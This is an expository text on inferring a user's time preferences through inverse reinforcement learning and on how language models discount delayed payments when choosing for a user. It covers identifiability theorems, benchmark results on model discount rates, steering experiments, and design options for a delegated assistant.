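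In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward for each outcome, such as 1 for winning a game of chess and −1 for losing, and a program finds by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Nobody can write such a list for a program that runs another person's affairs. In 2000, the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed working backwards from a person's actions to the rewards that would explain them. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published use of the idea. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off things like traffic, distance and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

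The program starts from an assumption about how people choose. If the user takes action a in situation s, the total value of that action to her is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the value she expects from then on),

where r is the immediate reward and γ the discount factor. The program assumes that she usually picks the action with the higher Q but sometimes slips, so that her odds of choosing a over b are

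exp[(Q(s, a) − Q(s, b))/σ].

When the noise σ is close to 0, she always takes the better action, and when it is very large, she chooses almost at random. The program then searches for the rewards that make her actual choices most probable.

A program that infers a user's rewards from her behaviour needs a value for the discount factor, γ, and Rawat and Rust note that researchers often treat γ as known. A wrong value does little harm for car journeys, because even at a discount rate of 35 percent a year, an hour's delay lowers the value of an outcome by only about 0.003 percent. It matters a great deal for pensions, fines and medical operations. If the program counts a payment as a reward on the day it arrives, γ will reflect the user's measured discount rate rather than how she weighs future well-being.

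### One rate for payments and bills

In Hardisty and Weber's second study, the average k for money was 0.58 for gains and 0.07 for losses. If a person had these values, an assistant that averaged them would use a k of about 0.33 for everything.

| Decision | Later amount at her own k | Later amount at k = 0.33 | What she would do | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive $250 now or $350 in a year | $222 | $263 | Take $250 now | Waits |
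| Pay $250 now or $300 in a year | $280 | $226 | Pay $250 now | Postpones |

By her own discount rates, the first mistake costs her $28 and the second $30. The assistant is too patient about the payment and too impatient about the bill. No single k can fix both, because the assistant would need a k above 0.40 to get the payment right and below 0.20 to get the bill right.

Fitting k to her choices doesn't help. Suppose she takes a payment of $250 now rather than $325 in a year, and on another day pays a bill of $250 now rather than $325 in a year. With a single k, anything that makes the later payment more attractive makes the later bill less attractive by the same amount. So if the program assigns probability p to her taking the payment now, it must assign 1 − p to her paying the bill now. The probability of both choices is then p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. If all the offers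 come in such pairs, with returns between 7 and 58 percent, the best-fitting single-rate model gives each option a probability of one half, although she always chooses the same way. Offers outside that range would give the program a usable k, but its value would depend on how many payments and how many bills were in the data.

As with the $10,000 tax error, a dislike of waiting can make her choices consistent with a single rate. She is indifferent between receiving $250 now and $395 in a year, and between paying a bill of $250 now and $267.50 in a year. A k of 0.325 fits both choices if having either the payment or the bill outstanding for a year also bothers her as much as losing about $48. But a k of 0 fits them too, if waiting for the payment bothers her as much as losing $145 and postponing the bill pleases her as much as gaining $17.50. If the program can freely add rewards for feelings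 like these, her choices no longer determine the rate.

### What choices can identify

Dynamic discrete choice, economists' version of inverse reinforcement learning, uses nearly the same equations. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) proves that for any discount factors an analyst assumes, some set of utilities reproduces the observed choices exactly. The set is unique once the analyst has fixed the utility of one option. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the assumed discount factors are right.

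*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) explains that, to learn the discount factor, an observer needs something that changes a person's future payoffs but not her current ones. Suppose the user can buy a concert ticket a year ahead. The price is always the same, but some programmes are better than others, and she knows the programme when she decides whether to buy. If she has a ticket on the night, she goes to half of the ordinary concerts and 90 percent of the good ones. In the choice model above, if staying at home is worth 0 and she goes with probability p, having the option to go is worth −ln(1 − p) units of noise. That is 0.69 for an ordinary concert and 2.30 for a good one, a difference of 1.61.

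Suppose she buys a ticket 30 percent of the time for ordinary concerts and 65 percent of the time for good ones. The logarithm of her odds of buying rises by 1.47. So when she buys a year ahead, she counts 1.47 of the 1.61 units, and her yearly discount factor is about 0.91. The calculation needs many such decisions and assumes that she is equally erratic in deciding whether to buy and whether to go. It also gives a factor only for concerts, so learning whether she discounts bills at the same rate would take a similar comparison for bills.

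The discount factor is harder to infer from decisions with consequences on several dates. Abbring and Daljord (2018) show in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that holding current utility fixed in this way narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, possibly more than one. Allowing for present bias adds a second unknown and requires at least three dates. Even then, Abbring and colleagues find that the data determine the product of present bias and the ordinary discount factor much better than either one alone. They suggest looking directly for the behaviour that defines present bias, such as a person reversing her choice as the date approaches, or giving up future options to protect herself from temptation.

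### Goals and mistakes

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) objected to treating every departure from perfect choice as random noise. Under that assumption, someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit would appear simply to like smoking. Their program considers many possible combinations of utilities, hyperbolic discount parameter k, noise and beliefs, and calculates how probable each combination is given the person's observed behaviour.

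The main example is a walk through a small grid of streets. A woman takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, which leads past a doughnut shop, and she goes into the shop. One explanation is that she is "naive" about her own discounting. She preferred the café from a distance and failed to foresee that she would prefer the doughnuts once they were close. A "sophisticated" person with the same tastes would foresee this and take a longer route. The program infers that the woman is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must like the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them when they are close.

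Evans and colleagues compared the program's conclusions with people's. In one experiment, 120 people rated explanations of such walks, and the highest ratings went to giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In another, 71 people wrote their own explanations and more often mentioned a false belief or a simple preference. The program ranked temptation, false belief and simple preference highest. In the last experiment, 50 people saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program gave a 59 percent probability that she really preferred the café, and 54 percent of the participants thought she did.

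With 50 participants, 54 percent can't be distinguished from an even split, so the last result is weak support. The walkers were also invented, so the experiments tested whether the program's inferences match an onlooker's, which can be wrong. The more lasting contribution was to infer tastes and discounting together, which also showed how easily one can be mistaken for the other. A walker who takes the long way round may like the café a lot and discount steeply, or like it less and discount less.

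In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split a person into a reward function, which contains her goals, and a "planner", which turns goals into actions and contains all her biases. They showed that for any behaviour and any goals, some planner leads from those goals to that behaviour. The same behaviour could therefore come from a perfectly rational person who wants exactly what she does, a perfectly irrational person who wants the opposite, or a person who wants nothing and acts from habit.

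Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit the evidence, fails here because the absurd explanations are among the simplest. "She wants whatever she does" takes few words, while a realistic account of human biases is long. Watching her in more situations doesn't help, since the same explanations fit whatever she does next. The observer has to add assumptions that don't come from the behaviour, about which goals are likely or what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions.

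Common sense may rule out a planner that always does the opposite of what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people judge each other's goals and mistakes fairly consistently, which suggests that they share the necessary assumptions. But the rival explanations of discounting are all plausible. A person who takes $250 now over $350 next year and pays $250 now to avoid a $300 bill later may have two discount rates and be acting on both correctly. She may instead have one rate and dislike waiting, or have one rate and be making a mistake about the bill. Researchers who study discounting disagree about which explanation is right, so a designer can't rely on common sense to choose.

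Later researchers tried to learn the planner from data or to build more realistic ones. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that a 2019 attempt to learn the planner and the goals in separate steps ran into serious practical difficulties. It also cites experiments from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), in which a wrong model of a person's biases led to large errors about her goals, and a more accurate model led to smaller ones.

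### When the assumed discounting is wrong

Skalse and Abate prove that this last finding, though encouraging, is not guaranteed to hold. They consider a program with unlimited data that assumes one exponential discount factor while the person uses another. They measure its error on a scale from 0, where the inferred goals give the same ranking of all courses of action as the true goals, to 1, where they give the reverse ranking. An error below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed, however close the two discount factors are. The result holds for all three standard models of choice, including the noisy one described above, and for any environment in which actions affect what happens.

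Suppose an action works like a loan, giving the user 90 units of reward now and taking away 100 in the next period, whatever she does then. An evening of drinking and the hangover might be an example. If her discount factor is 0.90, the two effects cancel out and she behaves exactly as she would if the action had neither, so we can't tell from her behaviour whether her goals include such a loan, or how big it is. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes the general point that behaviour leaves the rewards undetermined in this way even when the discount factor is known.

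With the correct factor, the freedom is harmless as long as her circumstances stay the same, because the same actions are best under every version of her goals. But at a factor of 0.91, the loan is worth 90 − 91 = −1, and one a hundred times as large is worth −100. Her goals with the large loan and her goals without it then differ by 100 units, which could outweigh everything else she wants. The program receives the same behaviour as input in both cases and returns the same answer, so it must be badly wrong in at least one.

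The theorem describes a worst case. Few people's goals include enormous pleasures followed by exactly matching pains, and a program that prefers modest rewards would often do better than this worst case. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that some of their related results rest on unusual reward functions. Still, a k of 0.33 for someone whose real values are 0.58 and 0.07 is a substantial error, and a designer who makes it has no general guarantee to rely on.

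Knowing exactly how someone discounts doesn't solve the problem if her discounting isn't exponential. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, each one period after the last. The person weights an outcome t periods away by 1/(1 + t). Before she buys, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she favours it. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and she would rather go home. If she is naive, she buys the membership and doesn't use it; if sophisticated, she never buys it; and if she is what Skalse and Abate call resolute, she sticks to the original plan and exercises.

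Suppose the program knows that she is naive and knows her discount function. Her behaviour fits the goals just described, but it fits these equally well:

| | Buying | Exercising | Afterwards | Buying, as she sees it | Exercising once she has bought | Exercising, with no discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of goals | −1 | −16 | 30 | 1 | −1 | 14 |
| Second set of goals | 1 | 5 | −12 | 1 | −1 | −7 |

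In the second set, she likes having a membership and enjoys exercise, but exercising leaves her in pain afterwards. She buys the membership for its own sake and never plans to exercise. The values that govern her choices are the same in both rows, so the two sets predict the same behaviour, including her slips. An assistant that tried to correct her present bias by giving every date equal weight would have her go to the gym in the first case and stay at home in the second.

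Skalse and Abate prove that the same problem arises in nearly every environment. Whatever the person's goals are, some other goals would produce the same behaviour under her discount function but different behaviour under another one, provided that the two functions discount the first period differently. Even infinite data would not solve this, because watching her skip the gym a thousand more times would only repeat what the program has already recorded. A change in her circumstances would help to distinguish the goals. If the after-effects of exercise came one period later, exercising would be worth −6 under the first set of goals and 1 under the second, so she would go less often if she had the first set and more often if she had the second.

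In both papers, discounting depends only on delay. Skalse and Abate don't consider people who discount small amounts more steeply than large ones, or gains more steeply than losses. The 2025 paper leaves the case where the program has the wrong non-exponential discount function to future work. An assistant that fitted one hyperbola to all of a user's choices would have the wrong function in this way.

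### Three explanations for impatience about small amounts

The effect of amount creates another ambiguity. Suppose a program records the user choosing many times between $20 now and $28 in a year, and between $200 now and $280 in a year. The return for waiting is 40 percent in both cases, but she waits for the $28 56 percent of the time and for the $280 92 percent of the time. She might discount small amounts more steeply, have an unusual value function of the kind Loewenstein and Prelec proposed, or choose carelessly when little is at stake. With the choice model used above, each explanation reproduces both percentages.

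| Explanation | Discount factor for a year | Value of $x | Size of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate depends on the amount | 0.723 for the small amounts, 0.800 for the large | x | 5% of the immediate amount |
| The value function is unusual | 0.814 for both | x + 13 | 5% of the immediate amount's value |
| Small choices are careless | 0.800 for both | x | $10, whatever the amount |

The explanations lead to different advice. If someone offered her $26 in a year instead of $20 now, an assistant using either of the first two explanations would recommend the $20. An assistant using the third would recommend waiting, because at a discount factor of 0.8 the $26 is worth $20.80 today.

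More choices between the same amounts would only make the two percentages more precise. Other questions would tell the explanations apart:

- **The same amounts without a delay.** If she is careless, she will take $20 over $28 on the same day about 31 percent of the time. Under the other two explanations she will almost never do so.
- **A lower return.** Offered $22 in a year instead of $20 now, she will wait 44 percent of the time if she is careless, but only 2 percent if her rate depends on the amount and 6 percent if her value function is unusual.
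- **The same amounts on different dates.** Ericson and Noor's test separates the first two explanations.

A shortage of money before payday is a fourth explanation, which the assistant can check against her accounts.

An assistant has an advantage over an economist here because it can ask the person questions. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that, if the discount factor is known, observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can identify her rewards up to a constant. Most records of behaviour don't contain such a contrast, but an assistant can create one with a few well-chosen questions. The answers would be hypothetical unless the assistant acted on some of them.

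### Methods that allow more than one rate

Some recent methods do not assume a single rate. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) study several experts who share the same rewards but have different, unknown discount factors. Their two algorithms find one set of rewards and a separate factor for each expert that together reproduce the experts' behaviour. A designer could adapt this to one user by treating their choices between payments and their choices between bills as if they came from two experts. The program could then find values near 0.58 and 0.07 instead of averaging them.

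The adaptation depends on the rewards being shared. If she dislikes having a bill outstanding and the program has no reward for that, her dislike will distort its estimate of the discount factor for bills. As Yao and colleagues point out, more sets of rewards can also explain the same choices when the discount factors are unknown. Someone has to decide in advance which choices share a discount factor. Two sizes of payment, gains and losses, and money, health and work already make twelve groups, and most users will never make enough decisions about their health to estimate the discount factors for those groups.

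*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows down the possibilities for rewards that change over time by assuming that they change only a few times, or that they are all built from the same few features. The second assumption would suit context-dependent discounting, because estimating separate effects of amount, sign and domain takes far fewer observations than estimating twelve unrelated rates. But Hardisty's tax-error experiment showed that the program couldn't simply add the effects of amount and sign.

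How much of this an assistant needs to know depends on how it will use the answer. Rawat and Rust note that some predictions about new situations hold for every set of rewards that fits the data. If the assistant only has to predict whether the user will take $250 now over $350 next year, as she has done many times before, it doesn't matter whether it attributes her choice to discounting, dislike of waiting or carelessness. The explanation matters when the assistant changes her situation, for example by taking over the chore of chasing late payments, or when it tries to act on what she wants rather than on what she does.

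## How language models trade off time when choosing for a user

Most AI assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, run on language models. An assistant can choose between earlier and later payments for a user even if nobody has estimated her discount rate, because training has given the model some tendency to wait or not to wait. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that nobody who delegates decisions can state her preferences about every case in advance. The model's own tendency determines the choice in the cases she hasn't covered.

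### A yearly rate from thousands of choices

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency in 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. They told each model that it was choosing for a user between $100 now and a larger amount in one month, six months, one year or five years. For the one-year delay, the later amount ran from $101 to $120 in one-dollar steps. Each model answered each of the 240 offers 20 times, with the options in reverse order half the time.

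The researchers then looked for the yearly interest rate, from 0 to 20 percent, that best fitted a model's choices. A model that always applied a rate of 5.3 percent would refuse $105 in a year and accept $106, but real models don't switch so sharply. Suppose a model waits for $105 in 20 percent of its answers, for $106 in 40 percent, for $107 in 60 percent, for $108 in 80 percent and for anything more every time. The best cutoff is between $106 and $107, and the model's answers differ from it by an average of 6 percent over the twenty amounts, so its consistency score for that delay is 0.94. A model that always took whichever option came second would score 0.5.

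The table gives the results for the newest models from each developer, all released in 2025. The last column comes from a second test, described below.

| Model | Yearly rate | Consistency | Correct when told the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3% | 0.95 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.8% | 0.91 | 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.5% | 0.82 | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 | 100% |
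| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 0.95 | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 0.95 | 100% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 5.9% | 0.88 | 97% |

Most of these rates are close to what a cautious investor might earn, and far below the average of 33 percent that Matousek and colleagues found for people. The models may be applying a market interest rate. That suits someone who can save and borrow freely, but not the user in the first section, whose rate for payments is 35 percent. If an assistant with GPT-5's rate had to choose for her between $250 now and $300 in a year, it would wait. At her own rate, the $300 is worth about $222 today, so waiting would cost her about $28.

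The choice between $100 now and $108 in a year also depends on the model. At their overall rates, GPT-5 would wait and Gemini 3 Pro Preview would take the $100. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was especially impatient when the delay was one month. Fish and colleagues say this would make sense if the model allowed for some cost of switching to the later payment. Benhabib and colleagues proposed a similar fixed cost for people, which raises the yearly rate far more over a month than over a year. Such a cost also lowers the consistency score, because no single rate fits both delays. When each delay was scored separately, the model scored at least 0.89.

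To check whether the rates depended on details of the prompt, the researchers gave six of the models a name for the user, chosen from a list of 36. The name made almost no difference, and differences between models accounted for 98 percent of the variation in rates. Only Gemini 3 Pro Preview treated men's and women's names differently. This is an easy test to pass, though. The offers were always in dollars, and people's rates change when an offer is worded as an interest rate instead.

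### Following a rate that the user supplies

In the second test, the prompt added that the user wanted decisions consistent with a particular yearly rate, between 1 and 20 percent with continuous compounding. The offers were close to the point of indifference. At 10 percent, $100 grows to $110.52 in a year, so the model should refuse $109 and $110 and accept $111 and $112. Over five years it grows to $164.87, but a model that compounded once a year would get $161.05 and wrongly accept $163.

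The 15 models that took this test answered between 94 and 100 percent of the questions correctly. A designer who knows which rate to use can therefore write it in the prompt, at least for simple choices like these. But the test measures whether a model can follow an instruction and do the arithmetic, not whether it can work out a user's rate for itself or notice when the rate it has been given doesn't apply. For example, a model told to use the user's 35 percent rate for payments would apply it to her parking fine as well.

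A prompt could instead list several rates, such as 35 percent for payments and 7 percent for bills. Models that can compound interest could probably apply such a list, but they would have to decide which rate covers a refund or a late fee. Fish and colleagues stated only one rate at a time.

### Other tests give different rates

Earlier results suggested the opposite. *LLM economicus?* (2024) reported that every model it covered discounted money more steeply than people do. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that a hyperbola closely fitted GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and other amounts delayed by up to five years. Both papers tested models that have long been superseded.

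*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, June 2026) reported that models discount several times less steeply than people. The study used Kirby's Monetary Choice Questionnaire, which has 27 choices between a small payment today and a larger one weeks or months later. The estimated k was 0.013 a day for the human comparison group, 0.0016 for a Claude model, a Gemini model and Qwen3-8B, and 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B. (The Qwen3 models are open models from Alibaba, with 8 billion and 4 billion parameters.)

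These models look patient only when compared with that group. A k of 0.0016 a day is 0.58 a year, so the model would need a return of 58 percent to wait a year. That is about ten times the typical rate in the $100 test, and it equals the average k for money gains in Hardisty and Weber's second study. The comparison group's k is 4.7 a year, which is very high even for people. The questionnaire used small payments and short delays, which both tend to raise people's rates. It is unclear whether they had the same effect on the models, because the two tests also used different models and prompts.

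For the two Qwen3 models, Rios-Sialer and colleagues also raised the later payment in each question until the model's choice changed, up to twenty times the immediate payment. With this method, the median k for Qwen3-4B was 0.018, seven times the questionnaire estimate. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, its choice never changed in 17 of the 27 questions. Some of the models' choices fit no discount rate. In one of those 17 questions, Qwen3-4B took $31 today over $620 in a week, on the grounds that the money would be available immediately. Qwen3-8B once chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had at once, although it had been told to answer as a heroin patient.

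Larger models choose more consistently, but some of them depend heavily on the order of the options. Thirty models chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the later payment 94 percent of the time when it was listed second and 17 percent of the time when it was listed first. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 100 and 23 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mostly chose the later payment in either order. Haiku's consistency score of 0.82 in the $100 test shows that it wasn't just choosing by position there. A model can therefore have a fairly steady discount rate for one kind of choice and none for another.

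Buchanan and Foster found a milder position effect when twelve models chose between risky investments. Moving an option changed how strongly a model favoured it but rarely changed the ranking, so position affected the ranking only when the options were nearly equal.

The best models take account of when the money is needed. In some versions of the $20,000 choice, the prompt set a deadline of one, two or five years, which only the six-month payment could meet. Claude Opus 4.7 always chose that payment, and GPT-5.4 did so at least 97 percent of the time. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, chose it about half the time, because it usually took whichever option was listed first.

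Some apparent impatience may come from imperfect decision-making rather than discounting. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes estimating a model's discount factor together with its tendencies to plan only one step ahead, to repeat its last action and to choose at random. A model that plans one step ahead ignores later rewards even if its discount factor would give them a lot of weight, just as a person may skip an investment she hasn't thought through.

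### Small and large amounts

Fish and colleagues always offered $100 as the immediate payment, so their data can't be used to test whether models show a magnitude effect. To test for one, researchers would have to multiply both payments by the same number and see whether models choose to wait for a lower return.

In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) asked Qwen3-32B, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, whether a user should take one amount now or another after a delay of between an hour and ten years. They multiplied both amounts by eight factors from 0.3 to 8, so that the immediate payment ranged from $30 to $800. This design could test whether the model's patience changes as the amounts grow, but they reported only averages over the eight sizes, both for the ordinary model and for versions they had made more or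 less patient, so the answer remains unknown.

Even separate results for each size would have missed a moderate effect of amount, because the later payment was always 1, 1.01, 1.1, 1.5, 2, 5, 10 or 100 times the immediate one. With no ratio between 1.1 and 1.5, a model that discounted large amounts at 12 percent a year and small ones at 45 percent would make the same choices about both over a one-year delay.

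In January 2026, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several open models with later payments of about $25, $55 and $85. If the models resembled people, their rates should have fallen by between a fifth and three fifths from the smallest payment to the largest. The researchers combined the three sizes, however, and estimated the chance that a model waits from

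b₀ + b₁ × (delay) + b₂ × (percentage gain from waiting),

where a higher total means a higher chance. In orderly discounting b₁ is negative and b₂ positive, so a longer delay calls for a larger gain.

Most of the models, including versions of Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3, did not require larger gains for longer delays. Qwen3-4B with reasoning turned on required smaller gains for longer delays. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, which required larger gains for longer delays with or without reasoning, although the size of those gains depended on whether it reasoned first. The other models have no stable discount rate, so it makes little sense to ask whether their rate falls with the amount.

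Rios-Sialer and colleagues raised the ten-year payment from $100,000 to $300,000 and $500,000 while leaving the earlier one at $20,000. With no deadline, GPT-5.4 chose the later payment 62.5 percent of the time when it was $100,000 and always when it was larger. For Claude Opus 4.7, the share rose from 81 to 100 percent. A larger later payment also brings a higher return, which is reason enough to wait for it, so this isn't a magnitude effect. Going from $20,000 to $100,000 over nine and a half years is a return of about 17 percent a year, and GPT-5.4 turned it down in more than a third of its answers. The earlier GPT-5 had a discount rate of only 4.9 percent for $100, which would be a poor guide to how its successor handles a large investment.

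### Losses, health and the environment

No one seems to have published a test of how language models discount delayed losses, health outcomes or environmental outcomes. Rios-Sialer and colleagues list domains other than finance among the questions for future work. We therefore don't know whether a model would postpone a user's parking fine or bring forward her knee operation, and the 5 percent discount rate that many models apply to $100 isn't evidence about either.

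Research on how models treat losses without a delay doesn't fill the gap. Tak and colleagues found little loss aversion when Qwen3 models accepted or refused gambles. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (October 2026) reports that eight of nine models rated gains as more strongly felt than equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion. But a constant difference of this kind can't by itself affect discounting, for the same reason that loss aversion can't.

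How the ratings change as amounts grow would matter more. Gemini 3 Flash rated small gains at 0.76 of the maximum and large gains at about 1, while it rated small losses at 0.19 and large losses at 0.51. Its ratings of losses rose by a much larger percentage as the amount grew. In Loewenstein and Prelec's model, a person with such a value function would discount losses less than gains, as most people do. But the ratings of large gains had reached the top of the scale, which may be the only reason they rose so little. A model's ratings of feelings may also have nothing to do with its choices.

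### Changing a model's patience

Prompts can shift a model's choices a good deal. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) compared models' choices under prompts that stressed either the future or the present. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later options when the prompt stressed the future. They adapted only partly to descriptions of who the decision-maker was or where they lived.

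Researchers can also steer a model by altering its internal activity. Mráz and Shenk used 400 questions, each with one answer about the near future and one about the distant future. They recorded Qwen3-32B's internal activity for both kinds of answer and calculated the average difference. Adding this difference while the model answered made it more patient, and subtracting it made it less patient.

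The table gives the results for the strongest steering at one of the model's 64 layers. The third column shows how many times the immediate payment the model needed in order to wait, averaged over all twelve delays. The last column converts this into the continuous yearly discount rate that would give an exponential discounter the same average. The conversion is rough, partly because the least patient version of the model reached the highest multiple on offer.

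| Steering of Qwen3-32B | Chose to wait | Average multiple needed | Approximate yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the short term | 36% | 8.34 | 119% |
| None | 55% | 2.67 | 55% |
| Towards the long term | 80% | 1.12 | 6% |

Steering moved this model across most of the range of discount rates that experimenters have found in people. The questions used to find the direction were not choices between payments, which makes the result more convincing. Random changes of the same size had smaller effects and did not consistently raise or lower the rate. But Mráz and Shenk acknowledge that answers about the distant future also tend to be more abstract and less urgent, so steering may change more than patience. Steering at full strength towards the long term also made the model worse at planning trips.

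Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a smaller effect in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Steering multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, and slightly stronger steering damaged the model's writing.

Neither group tried to give a model a particular discount rate. Buchanan and Foster did something similar for risk, training an open model further until its choices matched a chosen level of risk aversion. The same method would probably work for time preference, but a developer would need to know the target rate first, just as they would to write it in a prompt.

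Matching a particular user is harder than making a model more or less patient. The nearest thing to a test is an experiment in which Rios-Sialer and colleagues told Qwen3 models to answer the 27 questions as a heroin patient. In Kirby's original study, heroin patients had a k about twice that of the comparison group. The instruction raised k to about 1.6 times its original value in both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which is fairly close to the human difference, though k in both models was still far below the human values. But when Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, it chose the later payment in 22 of the 27 questions and wrote that waiting might help with recovery.

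Even a perfect imitation of heroin patients would reproduce only their average, and people within any group differ widely. A better test, which nobody seems to have published, would show a model some of one person's choices between sooner and later outcomes and ask it to predict the rest. Some of those predictions would be about bills or health, even though the examples were all about receiving money.

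## What an assistant could take over from a person with several rates

A developer who trains a model on one user's choices, or writes that user's discount rates into its prompt, still has to decide which of those choices the model should act on. The table compares the main experiments on people with the three claims from the first section: that one number predicts all of a person's choices, that one discount function over well-being produces them, and that patience is a trait.

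| Experiment | Finding | One number | One function | One trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thaler | People wanted a 300% return on $15 and 33% on $3,000 | Against | Possible, with an unusual value function | Not tested |
| Andersen and colleagues | Rates differed little between 1,500 and 3,000 kroner | For, within that range | Consistent | Not tested |
| Ericson and Noor | Discounting that varied with amount fitted 27 of 40 people better | Against | Against, unless their need for money changed | Not tested |
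| Read and colleagues | Stating an interest rate removed at least half the effect of amount | Against | Open | Not tested |
| Abdellaoui and colleagues | People discounted gains more than losses even after allowing for utility | Against | Against, unless dread is part of the outcome | For, between gains and losses of money |
| Hardisty and Weber | Sign mattered more than domain | Against | Open | Weakly for, between outcomes of the same sign |
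| Attema and colleagues | Median rates were 2.2% for health and 6.5% for money | Against | Open | Weakly for |
| Odum and colleagues | k for other goods was about three times k for money | Against | Open | Weakly for |
| Augenblick and colleagues | Present bias was stronger for effort than for money | Against | Consistent | Not tested |
| Disque and colleagues | Pure rates for consumption and the environment were almost equal | Against | For, in judgements about society | Not tested |

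The one-number claim holds only in the Danish experiment, which compared two fairly similar amounts. The one-function claim has held up better, partly because it is hard to test. The one-trait claim has some support but little practical use. Cohen and colleagues report that measures of time preference and self-regulation almost always explain less than 5 percent of the variation between people in economic behaviour that involves waiting, a correlation of at most about 0.22. They expect better measures to raise the figure, but not by much, because such behaviour has many other causes.

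A designer could respond in at least five ways:

1. Average the user's rates and apply the result to everything.
2. Keep a separate rate for each context.
3. Use one discount function, and explain the remaining differences with a value function.
4. Use the market interest rate for money, and ask her about things she can't trade.
5. Put every trade-off to her.

### Twenty small payments

A user who answers as Thaler's median respondents did has the same problem as the shop owner with 200 customers. If twenty customers each offer her $15 now or $30 in a year, she takes the $15 every time and collects $300. But if a single customer offered her $300 now or $600 in a year, she would wait.

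People also answer differently when payments come in a group. Frederick and colleagues describe an experiment in which the economist Ariel Rubinstein asked students to choose between two series of four payments. Each payment was $997 in one series and $1,000 in the other, but the $1,000 payments each came a month later. 34 percent preferred the earlier series. Two weeks afterwards, he asked about the last pair alone, $997 on 1 November or $1,000 on 1 December, and 54 percent preferred the earlier payment. Rubinstein suspected that the longer list had drawn attention away from the dates and towards the amounts.

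An assistant that uses an averaged rate makes the same choice however it groups the offers, but the choice can be a bad one. Thaler's respondents wanted returns of 300, 40 and 33 percent on the three prizes, which average 124 percent. At that rate, the assistant would take $3,000 now over $6,000 in a year, although the median respondent would have waited for $4,000.

If the assistant keeps a separate discount rate for each size of payment, its decisions depend on whether a sum is offered whole or in parts, and other people can exploit that. Suppose someone owes the user $6,000 in a year and wants to settle early. At the 33 percent annual rate she applies to large amounts, he would have to pay her about $4,500 today. But if he can first divide the debt into 200 debts of $30, an assistant that applies her 300 percent rate for small amounts will accept $7.50 for each, or $1,500 in all.

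An assistant that uses Loewenstein and Prelec's model still has to decide whether to apply the value function to each payment or to the total. If the discount function is 0.8 at one year, the later payment has to be worth at least 25 percent more than the earlier one to justify waiting. In the value function that fits Thaler's answers, $30 is worth only about 12 percent more than $15, but $600 is worth about 60 percent more than $300. An assistant offered twenty choices between $15 now and $30 in a year would therefore take the $15 each time if it valued each payment separately, but would wait if it valued the totals.

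The grouping doesn't matter if the assistant uses the market rate. A return of 100 percent is worth waiting for whether the user could otherwise earn 3 percent on savings or would have to borrow at 20 percent.

The standard model gives another, more general reason to prefer the answer about the total. In that model, a person judges an offer by how it changes everything she will consume, now and later. Frederick and colleagues find this standard compelling but doubt that people can meet it, because they would have to revise their whole spending plan for every offer. An assistant that runs the user's accounts can do most of that revising. Suppose the twenty offers arrive one a month. If the assistant always waits, the user has $15 a month less for a year, so she is never more than $180 short, and she ends up $300 ahead. It is probably easier for her to judge whether she can spare $180 than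 to say what waiting for $15 is worth.

Her answers about single payments should still count if each later payment would cause her trouble. A fixed cost of about $30 per payment fits Thaler's answers, so twenty separate payments would cost her $600 in trouble, and she would be right to refuse them. If the later money came as one payment, the same formula implies that she would accept a 100 percent return once four offers were combined. An assistant that chases the payments itself removes most of this cost.

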